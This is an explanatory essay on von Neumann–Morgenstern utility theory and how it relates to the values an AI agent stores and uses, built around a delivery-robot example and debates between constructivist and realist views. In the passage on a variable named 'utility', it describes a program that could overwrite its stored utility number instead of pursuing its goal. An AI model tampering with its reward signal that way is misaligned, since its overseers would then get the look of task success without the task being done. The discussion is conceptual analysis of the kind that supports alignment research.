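# Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and the values an AI agent stores and uses

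## What VNM utility is, and what an agent stores

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average, weighted by probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the idea in a 1944 book on game theory. They proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions. The proof is only about preferences, not about what goes on inside the agent. An AI system may contain many numbers, such as points written down by a programmer, rewards from training, and running estimates of how well a task is going. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how any of these relate to the VNM function, and about which of them should be called the agent's "true" utility function.

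The averaging is much older than 1944. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal, who proposed in letters to Pierre Fermat that a gamble is worth its expected amount of money, the sum of each prize times its probability. Under that rule, a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on is worth an infinite amount, because every prize adds fifty cents to the expectation. Yet hardly anybody would pay a large sum for the ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested instead averaging the satisfaction that money brings, which he took to grow as the logarithm of a person's wealth.

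By the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that anyone could measure satisfaction. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the problem with someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, but so do 100, 0 and −8. Frank Ramsey noticed in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of someone's preferences, and von Neumann later rediscovered this in a simpler form.

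### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet for an outing. An outcome here could be "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" but not "I have a bathing suit", because the suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts.

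A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The lottery pL + (1−p)M yields L with probability p and M otherwise, where L and M may be outcomes or lotteries. An outcome that is certain to happen counts as a lottery with one entry.

*Preference* is a comparative attitude. An agent that prefers one option to another finds the first more desirable or more choiceworthy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. L ≻ M means that the agent prefers L to M, L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them, and L ≿ M means that it either prefers L to M or is indifferent between them.

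A delivery robot's parcel might arrive on time (A), late (B) or broken (C). The robot prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C. It must choose between two roads. The slow road makes the parcel late for certain. The fast road is bumpy and gives a 0.75 chance of A and a 0.25 chance of C. This is slightly worse than the lottery the robot considers equal to B, so the robot takes the slow road.

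### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions now usually appear as four axioms, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, such that M ~ pL + (1−p)N.
- Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the preference as it was.

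*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth axiom, reduction, under which the agent is indifferent between two lotteries that lead to the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages each has. Other presentations treat such lotteries as the same lottery, which has the same effect.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because an agent may neither prefer one of two options nor judge them equally good. For example, a person who cannot say whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's need not think that the two contain exactly the same amount.

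Maurice, an example in the textbook, has preferences that violate transitivity. He prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to home because staying home would be cowardly. Because these preferences form a cycle, no assignment of numbers to the three options can represent them.

The continuity axiom rules out valuing one thing infinitely more than another. The LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory* points out that, taken to the extreme, this means anyone who prefers green socks to red ones must accept some tiny reduction in their chance of immortality to get the green ones. In 1952, Melvin Hausner worked out the theory without this axiom. It replaces the single utility function with an ordered list of functions, each of which counts only when all the earlier ones tie. The LessWrong essay argues that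 dropping the axiom seldom matters, because the first function in the list behaves almost exactly like VNM utility.

The theorem depends most on the independence axiom, which has also drawn most of the criticism. Suppose the robot's customer has a one-half probability of cancelling the order before the parcel leaves. The chance of cancellation is the same for both roads, so by independence the robot still prefers the slow one. The usual defence of the axiom is that a lottery pays out only one of its prizes. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also owns the right shoe, but nobody receives two rival prizes from one lottery, so neither prize can add to the other's worth.

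Although the independence condition is central to the theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it, even in the third edition of their book, as Fishburn and Wakker showed in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995). They applied the mixing operation to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which is legitimate only if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never changes how the mixture ranks. In symbols, if P ~ P′, then λP + (1−λ)Q ~ λP′ + (1−λ)Q. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first stated the condition explicitly in print, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*.

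A standard objection to independence concerns fairness. A parent is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, yet prefers tossing a coin for it to either. Independence implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either gift. *VNM expected utility theory* considers redescribing the outcomes, so that "the daughter gets the car by a fair toss" is different from, and slightly better than, "the daughter gets the car". This makes the parent's preference consistent with independence, but it also makes it doubtful that the theorem applies to her. The proof assumes a source of chance that the agent does not care about, with probabilities it knows, and this parent does care how chance enters into the decision.

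Whether people or AI systems actually meet the four conditions is a matter for experiment.

### The theorem, and how to build the function

The theorem has two parts. First, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L), the *expected utility* of L, is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ) for a lottery that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on. Second, another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if v = a·u + b for some positive number a and some number b. In other words, the preferences determine everything about u except the choice of zero and unit.

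This kind of proof, which starts from conditions on preferences and derives numbers that describe them, is called a *representation theorem*. Buchak points out that the theorem is useful in practice because people may not be able to tell their precise utilities by introspection. Their utility functions can still be recovered from their pairwise preferences.

To recover the robot's utilities, we set the best outcome, A, to 1 and the worst, C, to 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like those marking the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. We then find the lottery between A and C that the robot considers exactly as good as B. Continuity guarantees that such a lottery exists. Here, that lottery gives a 0.8 chance of A, so u(B) = 0.8.

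Any other lottery then reduces to a chance of A against C. Suppose a lottery gives a 0.3 chance of A, a 0.5 chance of B and a 0.2 chance of C. By independence, the robot can swap B for its equivalent gamble, a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C, without loss. This adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the chance of A, so the lottery is equivalent to a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. Its expected utility is also 0.7. Expected utility on this scale is the equivalent chance of the best outcome, so an agent that prefers A to C wants it to be as high as possible.

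The same method works for outcomes better than A or worse than C. Let D be a parcel on time plus a return load collected, and suppose the robot is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of D or C. Then 0.5·u(D) = 1, so u(D) = 2. Let E be a collision with a cyclist, and suppose the robot is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 0.99 chance of A and a 0.01 chance of E. Then 0 = 0.99 + 0.01·u(E), so u(E) = −99. This large negative utility describes how the robot trades off risks, and is not evidence of how it would feel about a collision or whether it feels anything.

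The method seems circular because it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and then finds the utilities that it maximises. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that all measurement of hidden quantities works backwards in this way, from an assumed link to something observable. The method yields no utility function for some agents, such as Maurice or an agent that would not give up B for any gamble between A and C.

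### Zero, unit and the numbers in between

The zero point and unit of a VNM utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying the robot's utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 by 100 and adding 20 gives 120, 100 and 20, which describe its preferences equally well. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.64 and 0. These numbers keep the outcomes in the same order, but their probability-weighted averages rank some gambles differently than the robot does.

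| Scale | A, on time | B, late | C, broken | Slow road (B for certain) | Fast road (0.75 A, 0.25 C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 100u + 20 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 95 |
| u² | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The slow road, which the robot prefers, scores higher on the first two scales, but the fast road scores higher on the squares. The squares also contradict the indifference used to set B's number, because B now scores 0.64 while the gamble the robot considers equally good scores 0.8.

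Changing the zero and unit of the scale preserves the ratios between differences. The step from B to A is a quarter of the step from C to B on both scales (0.2 against 0.8 on the first, 20 against 80 on the second). Ratios between the numbers themselves are meaningless, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10; in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50.

Ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough to guide a choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rational choice illustrates this with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. If being dry and unencumbered has utility 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, with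 an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it.

VNM utilities can't be compared between agents, because each agent's scale has its own zero and unit. If a second robot also has late parcels at 0.8, that does not necessarily mean lateness is equally bad for both. VNM utility does not measure well-being either. It already reflects an agent's wariness of gambles, wherever in the agent that comes from, so it needs no separate allowance for caution. For example, if someone refuses to stake $100 on a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, their u($100) exceeds 0.1·u($1,000) + 0.9·u($0).

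### What is inside the agent

Nothing so far depends on how the robot is built. Suppose an engineer opens it up and looks for utility-like quantities that the robot holds and uses when it chooses. Such quantities are an agent's *stored values*.

The simplest kind is a hand-written objective, a table or formula that a programmer puts into the code. Suppose the robot's table gives 10 points for on time, 6 for late and 0 for broken. The table assigns points to outcomes, or at least to outcomes as the robot's instruments record them, and ranks the three correctly. But the points are not the robot's VNM utility. By the table, the fast road averages 7.5 points and the slow road 6, yet the robot takes the slow road because a safety routine elsewhere in the code subtracts ten points times the chance of a breakage from every plan. That leaves the fast road with 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 and the slow road with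 6.

Together, the table and the routine act like a single table of 10, 6 and −10. Adding 10 to each value and dividing by 20 gives 1, 0.8 and 0. The robot's choices therefore fit one VNM function perfectly, even though no line of the code contains that function and the table that looks most like a utility function gives the wrong answer at the fork. Whoever describes the robot can decide how much of its machinery to count as stored values, and if they include the routine, the stored values match the VNM function exactly.

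Many AI systems learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error in which the system receives a number, the *reward*, at each step. The robot might receive −0.01 for every minute on the road and 1 on delivery. Each reward is for a single step, meaning the situation, the action taken and often the next situation. A VNM outcome is more like a whole journey, so its nearest counterpart is the total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The finished system need not store the reward, because engineers can compute it on their own machines, use it to adjust the robot's neural network, and ship only the network. Other systems keep the reward formula and plan with it.

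A *value function* estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, given how the system will act from then on. A common variant gives an estimate for each action in each situation. Suppose the robot's only reward comes at the end of the journey and equals 1, 0.8 or 0. At the fork, an accurate value function puts the slow road at 0.8 and the fast road at 0.75. These are the expected utilities of two lotteries, so they depend both on how good each outcome is for the robot and on what it believes about the roads. If the city resurfaces the fast road, that road's value goes up, even though no outcome has become better or worse.

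A *policy* is the rule a system uses to go from a situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. It may use a value function, or it may contain no scores at all. For example, a robot's only relevant instruction might be to take the fast road when the chance of a breakage is below 0.2, and the slow road otherwise. If the chance of a breakage is q, the fast road has expected utility 1 − q and the slow road 0.8, so the instruction agrees with u at every fork of this kind. The 0.2 in the instruction is a threshold, not the utility of anything. Many neural-network policies do produce a number for each action, which sets how likely the system is to take that action.

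Learned activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input, such as a camera image or a sentence. Training shapes them, and no programmer assigns them a meaning. They relate first to that input, and so to the situation as the network receives it. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether some combination of activations also tracks how good an outcome is, and whether the network's choices depend on that combination.

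### Three meanings of "true utility function"

People apply the phrase "utility function" to nearly all of this. Gooen's *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions* separates the uses, in response to confusion over the term in work on programs that encode utility functions. A *descriptive* utility function is somebody's best estimate of what an agent values, and it can describe a piece of code as well as a pattern of behaviour. An *operational* one is a program that runs and optimises for the function. In these terms, u is descriptive of the robot and the points table is operational, though u is an unusually strict description because it must fit every preference exactly. Gooen adds that an operational function may not represent anyone's true values, and that writing a program around it may just be an effective way to get the program to do something else.

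Gooen also distinguishes *terminal* utilities, which concern what an agent ultimately cares about, from *proximal* ones, which concern particular actions and states and approximate their effect on the terminal ones, much as a value function relates to reward. Another distinction is between computing utilities and storing them, since an agent can compute them on demand for the few options before it without holding a complete table. A reader of the essay replied that the "native format" of our values might not be a utility function. Describing a change of preferences as a change in the utility function would then be like reporting that a body's centre of mass had moved without mentioning the body. Gooen largely accepted the point but doubted that better tools exist yet.

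The word "true" has at least three meanings. In the first, the true function is the one that represents the preferences the agent actually has. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the phrase this way in an argument for expected utility, where it appears as a separate premise. The premise needs a defence, because several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rational choice object that an agent can fit a utility function without having one. For the robot, the true function in this sense is u, with late parcels at 0.8. An engineer who read only the values 10, 6 and 0 in the code would be wrong about what the robot prefers.

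In the second meaning, the true function is the *designer's objective*, the standard the maker uses to judge the agent's behaviour. Suppose the delivery company loses customers over broken parcels and would assign a late parcel 0.95 on the same scale. At a fork where the fast road has a 0.1 chance of a breakage, the robot takes the fast road because its expected utility of 0.9 exceeds the 0.8 the robot assigns to a late parcel. The company would prefer the slow road, since 0.9 is less than 0.95. The robot has chosen correctly by its own preferences, so a critic who says it failed to maximise its true utility function means the company's function.

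The third meaning is the preferences the agent would have after reflection. On the scale Gooen proposes, level 0 is a person's momentary intuition and each later level represents ten times as much careful research, so level 3 corresponds to about 1,000 hours. An outsider may well aim at a high level. Jane, for example, may discount what Bob says he values now in favour of what she expects him to conclude later. But the same reader raised the possibility that different ways of deliberating never converge on the same result, in which case there is no single function to refer to. This meaning has little application to a robot with fixed code, but it matters more for people and for any AI system that can revise its own aims.

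Late parcels thus have a value of 0.6 in the points table (with 10 rescaled to 1), 0.8 in the robot's preferences and 0.95 in the company's objective. A robot that could reflect might arrive at a fourth number. Disputes over which number is the real one are only partly about words. Buchak separates two questions that philosophers ask about utility in people: whether preferences define it or merely reveal it, and whether it refers to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. Applied to AI agents, these questions lead to four views of how the VNM function relates to the stored values.

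According to *constructivism*, utility is only a numerical description of preferences, so an agent has a utility function if its preferences fit one, whatever it stores. According to *realism*, utility is a state of the agent that helps cause its preferences and choices, so a function could fit every choice and still not be the agent's utility function. A third view is that stored values are tools for achieving an objective outside the agent, such as its designer's, and can work well without resembling that objective. A fourth is that agents will come to store their utility function explicitly as they grow more capable.

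## The view that utility only describes choices

To a constructivist, the delivery robot has preferences that meet the four axioms, and its utility function u is a short way of writing them down. Looking for u among the robot's parts is like looking for a country's average income in one of its houses. The points table and the safety routine are parts of the robot, and they help to explain why it prefers the slow road. They don't compete with u, because u only describes the robot's preferences.

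Constructivism is a claim about utility and doesn't specify what a preference is. Many economists treat preferences as descriptions too. On this *behavioural* reading, preferring the slow road just means taking it, or being disposed to take it, when both roads are open. Most philosophers who write on decision theory favour a *mentalistic* reading, on which a preference is a state of mind, such as a judgement that one option is better all things considered. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, compares the two and defends the behavioural reading. Combining constructivism with the behavioural reading gives a theory of consistent choice that involves almost no claims about minds or mechanisms.

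### Why economists left the mechanism out

The ordinalists had taught economists to distrust measurements of satisfaction, and the 1944 theorem seemed to bring them back. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took the harmless reading, that the new numbers only encoded preferences among gambles. They argued that people behave *as if* they computed expected utilities, much as an expert billiard player shoots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls. The equations predict his shots even if he knows no mathematics. Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* extended the method to belief by deriving probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given.

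An obvious objection is that a description based on choices can't explain those choices. The economist Ian Little answered it in 1949 by comparing the description to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the map-makers had only the terrain to work from. The comparison partly holds. A map shows where a hill lies in relation to the next river, and a utility function shows how one choice fits with the rest. But a map doesn't explain how the hills formed, and Thoma grants that the kind of explanation a utility function gives is thin.

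In return, economists get a more general theory. People choose out of habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. Economists can use a theory that names no mechanism without settling those disagreements. They can also apply it to animals whose psychology is presumably unlike ours, and researchers have fitted it to the choices of rats, pigeons and monkeys. An economist can ask whether a firm's purchases are consistent, even though a firm has no single mind to hold desires. The theory applies to programs in the same way. Two delivery robots that always make the same choices have the same u, even if one uses a points table and a safety routine while the other has only a threshold for the risk of a breakage.

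Even on this view, describing an agent's choices can require some facts about its internal mechanism. Suppose the robot's map is out of date and it drives into a closed road. If we describe the option as "a closed road", the choice looks inconsistent with all its other choices. If we describe it as "a road that is open according to the robot's map", the choice is consistent with them. Thoma accepts that the options in a model have to fit what the agent believes or perceives about them. She considers this a small concession because it brings in what the agent registers but not what it wants, though the concession matters a good deal later in this report.

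### Giving advice and explaining actions

Decision theory is used normatively, to tell agents how they ought to choose, and descriptively, to predict and explain how they do choose. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) prefers the mentalistic reading for descriptive purposes, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real quantities. For normative purposes, he argues that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable. On that reading, utilities and degrees of belief merely represent an agent's preferences.

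The advice to maximise expected utility depends on what utility is. Suppose an agent contains a quantity that measures how strongly it desires each outcome. The VNM theorem gives it no reason to maximise the average of that quantity rather than some more cautious function of it. The theorem only guarantees that an agent with consistent preferences maximises the average of *some* function, which may be a different one. The robot can therefore take the slow road without being irrational, even though the fast road scores higher on average in its points table. If utility is instead whatever represents the agent's preferences, this problem doesn't arise. "Maximise expected utility" then means "have preferences that satisfy the axioms", and the axioms can be judged on their own merits.

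But this may be too little advice. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's 2009 book *Decision Theory and Rationality* recounts the objection that if utility measures preference and choice reveals preference, the theory can't restrict what an agent does in a new situation. Suppose the robot could, for the first time, leave a parcel with a neighbour. That outcome has no utility until the robot makes choices involving it, so the first such choice can't be a mistake. The theory can only require later choices to be consistent with it. Constructivists can accept this if all they want from rationality is consistency. Someone who wants to know whether the robot was right to trust the neighbour will need another standard, such as the delivery company's.

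Thoma disputes the part of Okasha's view that favours the mentalists. Philosophers usually defend the mentalistic reading by arguing that we explain actions by beliefs and desires, and that utility theory is a refined version of such explanations. Thoma's counterexample is her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both drinks available each time. Her flatmate has a good explanation: Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

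Suppose the flatmate now builds a decision-theoretic model of her choices. If the outcomes are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", her choices contradict each other. He can't resolve the contradiction by treating her as indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted and she had to look for it. So he has to describe the outcomes in more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, the time she has and how much milk is left. The preferences in the finished model are between long descriptions of whole mornings, whereas the desires in his ordinary explanation were for simple things like the taste of coffee.

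A mentalist who takes the model literally therefore has to credit her with attitudes to whole mornings, which people often seem to lack. Someone half asleep may make coffee thinking only of coffee. Her choices can still be consistent, since a meeting that day would have stopped her. The mentalist can reply that something must have weighed the meeting against the taste, and that the result is the attitude in question. Thoma answers that the weighing may lead directly to a choice, and that an extra mental state in between explains nothing further. Knowing about that state would also tell us little. A child who says she swapped one trading card for another "because I preferred it" hasn't told us whether the new card completes a set or is just prettier. We work out such reasons from the pattern of swaps, which is equally good evidence whether or not we think of preferences as mental.

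Her argument about parsimony is weaker for machines whose internals we can inspect. The robot with the safety routine computes an overall score for each road before it moves, and an engineer can read that score. Her argument about generality still holds, because the same u describes both this robot and the one with only a threshold, which computes no such score.

### A variable named "utility"

Programmers can name any variable "utility", and this causes confusion, as the LessWrong discussion *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* shows. The person who started it asked whether a rational agent should refuse any change to its utility function, because the change would do badly by the current function, or welcome any change that would give higher scores under the new one. One participant replied that the question was confused, because if you want to change the function, it doesn't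 describe what you want and so isn't your utility function.

The questioner then offered a few lines of code that set a variable called Utility to the number of paperclips created and repeatedly took whatever action would maximise Utility, and asked whether such a program would edit its own code. The same participant answered that an agent whose utility really is proportional to paperclips would not want to, since no other function would lead to more paperclips. After another exchange, he identified the source of the misunderstanding: "It's not a variable called Utility."

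The lines of code don't settle what the program prefers, because it could carry them out in two ways. It could predict how many paperclips each action would lead to and choose the action with the most. Its VNM function would then count paperclips. Or it could predict what number the Utility variable will hold after each action and choose the action with the highest number. Its VNM function would then depend on the number stored in the variable, and its best action may be to overwrite that number with an enormous one and make no paperclips. Both programs contain the same line defining Utility as a number of paperclips, but in the second program that line is misleading.

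The participant then described utility as "the actual true goal of the agent". A constructivist would not go that far, because a goal sounds like something in the agent that produces its preferences, while a constructivist's utility function only describes them.

Settling the matter by definition also means that no example could count against the claim that a rational agent never wants a different utility function. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an agent might change its utility function as part of a bargain or a commitment, and was told that such an agent is following its utility function, not changing it. The claim therefore doesn't help an engineer predict what a particular program will do to its own code. The engineer has to find out how the program evaluates its options.

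### The twitching robot

The same worry applies to the whole view, because if any behaviour fits some utility function, we learn nothing about an agent from hearing that it has one. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah raised this objection to a common argument in AI safety. According to that argument, a machine much cleverer than us would have removed any inconsistency we could spot, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous.

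Shah's reply was that everything looks like a maximiser of expected utility. Suppose an agent's complete policy gives an action for every history of events so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over a run of 100 steps, following the policy scores 100, and any run that departs from it scores 99 or less. This also holds in a world with chance, because the policy scores 1 at every step whatever happens. If an agent could lengthen its run by departing from the policy, doing so might raise its total. Assigning 1 to every complete history in which the agent follows its policy, and 0 to all others, fixes this. In a world without chance, the only history that gets 1 is the one the agent actually produces.

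Shah applies the construction to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action beginning with the letter A, and an agent that follows a random list of actions. Each maximises its own U and nobody can exploit it, yet none appears to be trying to do anything. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made this observation before Shah, and describes such an agent as one that just wants to make the right twitch in each situation, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far.

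In a predictable world, any behaviour an observer sees is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Most of the axioms are about lotteries, and the observer sees none. The remaining requirement is a transitive ranking of histories, which the observer can always satisfy by putting the history that happened at the top. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), adds that the axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, most of them about choices it will never face. A record of behaviour contains only the choices the agent made over time, and nobody can call it coherent or incoherent without first deciding what the outcomes are.

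He tries two ways of doing this, using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. This is the standard example of a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it worse off by its own preferences. If an outcome is a whole course of events, nothing is wrong with the traveller's choices, since he evidently likes making the round trip. If an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, his choices seem irrational, because he has spent $150 to return to a place he could have stayed in.

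But instantaneous states leave out things that people reasonably care about. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world shows whether that has happened, since records can vanish or be false. A musician may want to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to the state he started from, because he is older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, he paid to reach a new state, so he isn't incoherent under this definition either. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

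### Coarser outcomes and simpler functions

Describing outcomes coarsely is one way to give the view some content. Suppose the delivery robot has only three possible outcomes, which are on time, late and broken. It takes the fast road when the chance of breaking there is 0.3, and the slow road when that chance is 0.1. On a scale where on time is 1 and broken is 0, the first choice means that a late parcel is worth at most 0.7, and the second means that it is worth at least 0.9, so no utility function fits both choices. If a robot's choices do fit a utility function, it has passed a test that it could have failed, and we can then predict every other choice of this kind from a single number, the value of a late parcel.

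The twitching robot fails as well. Suppose it faces two levers, the left one releasing oil and the right one sand, and its twitch always hits the left lever. It "chooses" oil. If we swap the contents, it "chooses" sand. Indifference doesn't explain this, because the robot would still hit the left lever if we added a small penalty for doing so. The robot is not responding to what is on offer. Thoma's small concession therefore excludes the robot, since she applies the theory only to agents that respond consistently to what they believe or register about their surroundings.

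Yet a defender can avoid either result by describing the outcomes more finely. "Oil from the left lever" may count as a different outcome from "oil from the right lever". A late parcel may be worth 0.95 to the delivery robot after it turns down a 0.1 risk, but only 0.6 after it turns down a 0.3 risk. The axioms allow this. Thoma's flatmate rightly did the same thing when he added the meeting to the description of breakfast. In Ngo's example, a customer refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later. We would normally call that inconsistent, but the second offer leads to a different outcome, in which he has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. We leave out details like that memory, or the exact pattern of static on a television screen, because they don't matter to us, but no coherence theorem prevents an agent from caring enormously about them.

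So under this reply, preferences alone don't settle whether an agent has a utility function in any interesting sense. Somebody also has to say which differences between outcomes count. Ngo thinks this concession is fatal to the original argument about clever machines, because once we sort outcomes by features that humans find important, the theorems no longer show that an advanced agent must be consistent about them. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about "goal-directedness", a notion he takes from Shah that is at least openly subjective.

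The other way to restore some content is to allow fine-grained descriptions but require the utility function to be simple. Shah's U can't be used to predict behavior, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the whole policy. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that simulates the world and scores every history, and it is far shorter. By contrast, a strong player can predict a good chess program's next move better from the short description "it will play whatever helps it win" than from an afternoon with the source code. By this standard, only the chess program has a utility function worth mentioning.

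This seems the better of the two replies, because it matches the reason economists wanted utility functions. It still makes a concession, since how short a description is depends partly on the language it is in, and how useful it is depends on who is using it. For example, many people find it most useful to treat their laptop as a stubborn creature with plans of its own, mostly because they know little about laptops. The simplicity requirement also comes from outside the theorem. It is easy to prove that some u exists, but we need evidence about the particular agent to support the more interesting claim that a *simple* one fits.

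Some of that evidence may come from inside the agent. Shah himself expects that an agent known to maximise an explicitly represented utility function would show goal-directed behaviour most of the time, because a function has to be relatively simple for anyone to represent it explicitly. Evidence from inside the agent can also help decide which outcomes to count as different. Two engineers who sort the delivery robot's outcomes differently may disagree about whether it has a utility function, without either being wrong about its behaviour. They could settle the disagreement by using the distinctions that the robot's sensors and code make, but they would have to look inside the robot to find them.

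## The view that utility is an internal cause of choice

Realists hold that utility is a state of the agent that exists apart from its preferences and helps to cause them. An engineer who opens the delivery robot to see how it sorts outcomes may also find something that weighs them, and a realist would look there for the robot's utility function, if it has one. On this view, "A late parcel has utility 0.8" is a claim about the robot's machinery. Realists, unlike constructivists, therefore accept that the claim could be false even if it fits every choice the robot will ever make.

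### Being described as a maximiser and being one

Theorems like Savage's establish that we can describe a consistent agent as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against a common reading of these theorems by pointing out that we can also describe a bank machine as a human teller who never tires of work, though nobody concludes that there is a teller inside. The theorems likewise leave open whether the agent really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it and acts on them in the way we describe.

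Their other example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out maximising expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he attaches a high utility to her being in danger, yet he prefers and carries out the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, and these no longer describe his state of mind.

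One might object that no such mind is possible, since a desire with no effect on what someone prefers is hardly a desire. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this may be right, but it relies on an assumption about how desire and preference are connected, which the theorem doesn't supply.

Suppose programmers use a table of values to work out the best road at every fork, save the answers in a list, and install both the table and the list in the robot. Somebody later changes the table to give 0 for a parcel delivered on time and 10 for a broken one. The robot consults only the list, so it continues to protect its parcels. A realist shouldn't say that the robot now wants them broken, because realists hold that utility helps cause choices, and the new table causes none. So a realist can't identify an agent's utility just by finding plausible numbers in its memory. The realist has to say what a state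 must do to count as utility, and then check that something in the agent does it.

Inferring utilities from preferences alone requires an assumption that links the two. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption will be either an unsupported empirical claim or a definition of little interest. The empirical claim fits people badly. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If we explain this by saying that they get a special pleasure from grocery bargains, and count every other impulse and bias as part of utility too, then utility becomes whatever remains of preference after we subtract belief, and nobody can fail to maximise it.

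A more cautious claim is that the theorem *would* describe people's utilities if their preferences were consistent. No one has evidence about such people, who might have become consistent in many different ways. Meacham and Weisberg compare this claim to saying that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. That may be true, but we can imagine perfect utilitarians who have them.

The remaining option is to define "utility" as whatever the theorem delivers, which is close to what constructivists do. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the advice to maximise expected utility then only repeats the demand to satisfy the axioms, so the theorem adds nothing to the argument. They also think this definition can fail to fault someone for acting against the utilities he actually has. Suppose Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking the aged whisky in front of him but pours it down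 the sink. Under the definition, he has broken no rule if some puritan could have had the same preferences and maximised expected utility by acting on them.

None of this shows that utilities exist inside anyone. Meacham and Weisberg treat utility as a refinement of the everyday idea of desire, and they leave psychologists to find out whether the refined idea is viable. Their evidence about groceries and cockroaches concerns people, so it doesn't count against a machine whose choices satisfy the axioms. The bank machine is the part of the argument that applies unchanged to AI agents.

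### Different numbers, same choices

A realist can still use the theorem to measure utility. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, distinguishes the problem of justifying decision theory's claims about rational belief and desire from the problem of measuring their degrees, and reads Ramsey's proof as solving a measurement problem. Similarly, the lottery method that gave u(B) = 0.8 would measure a quantity that the robot already has. But the method works only if the robot averages the numbers it stores.

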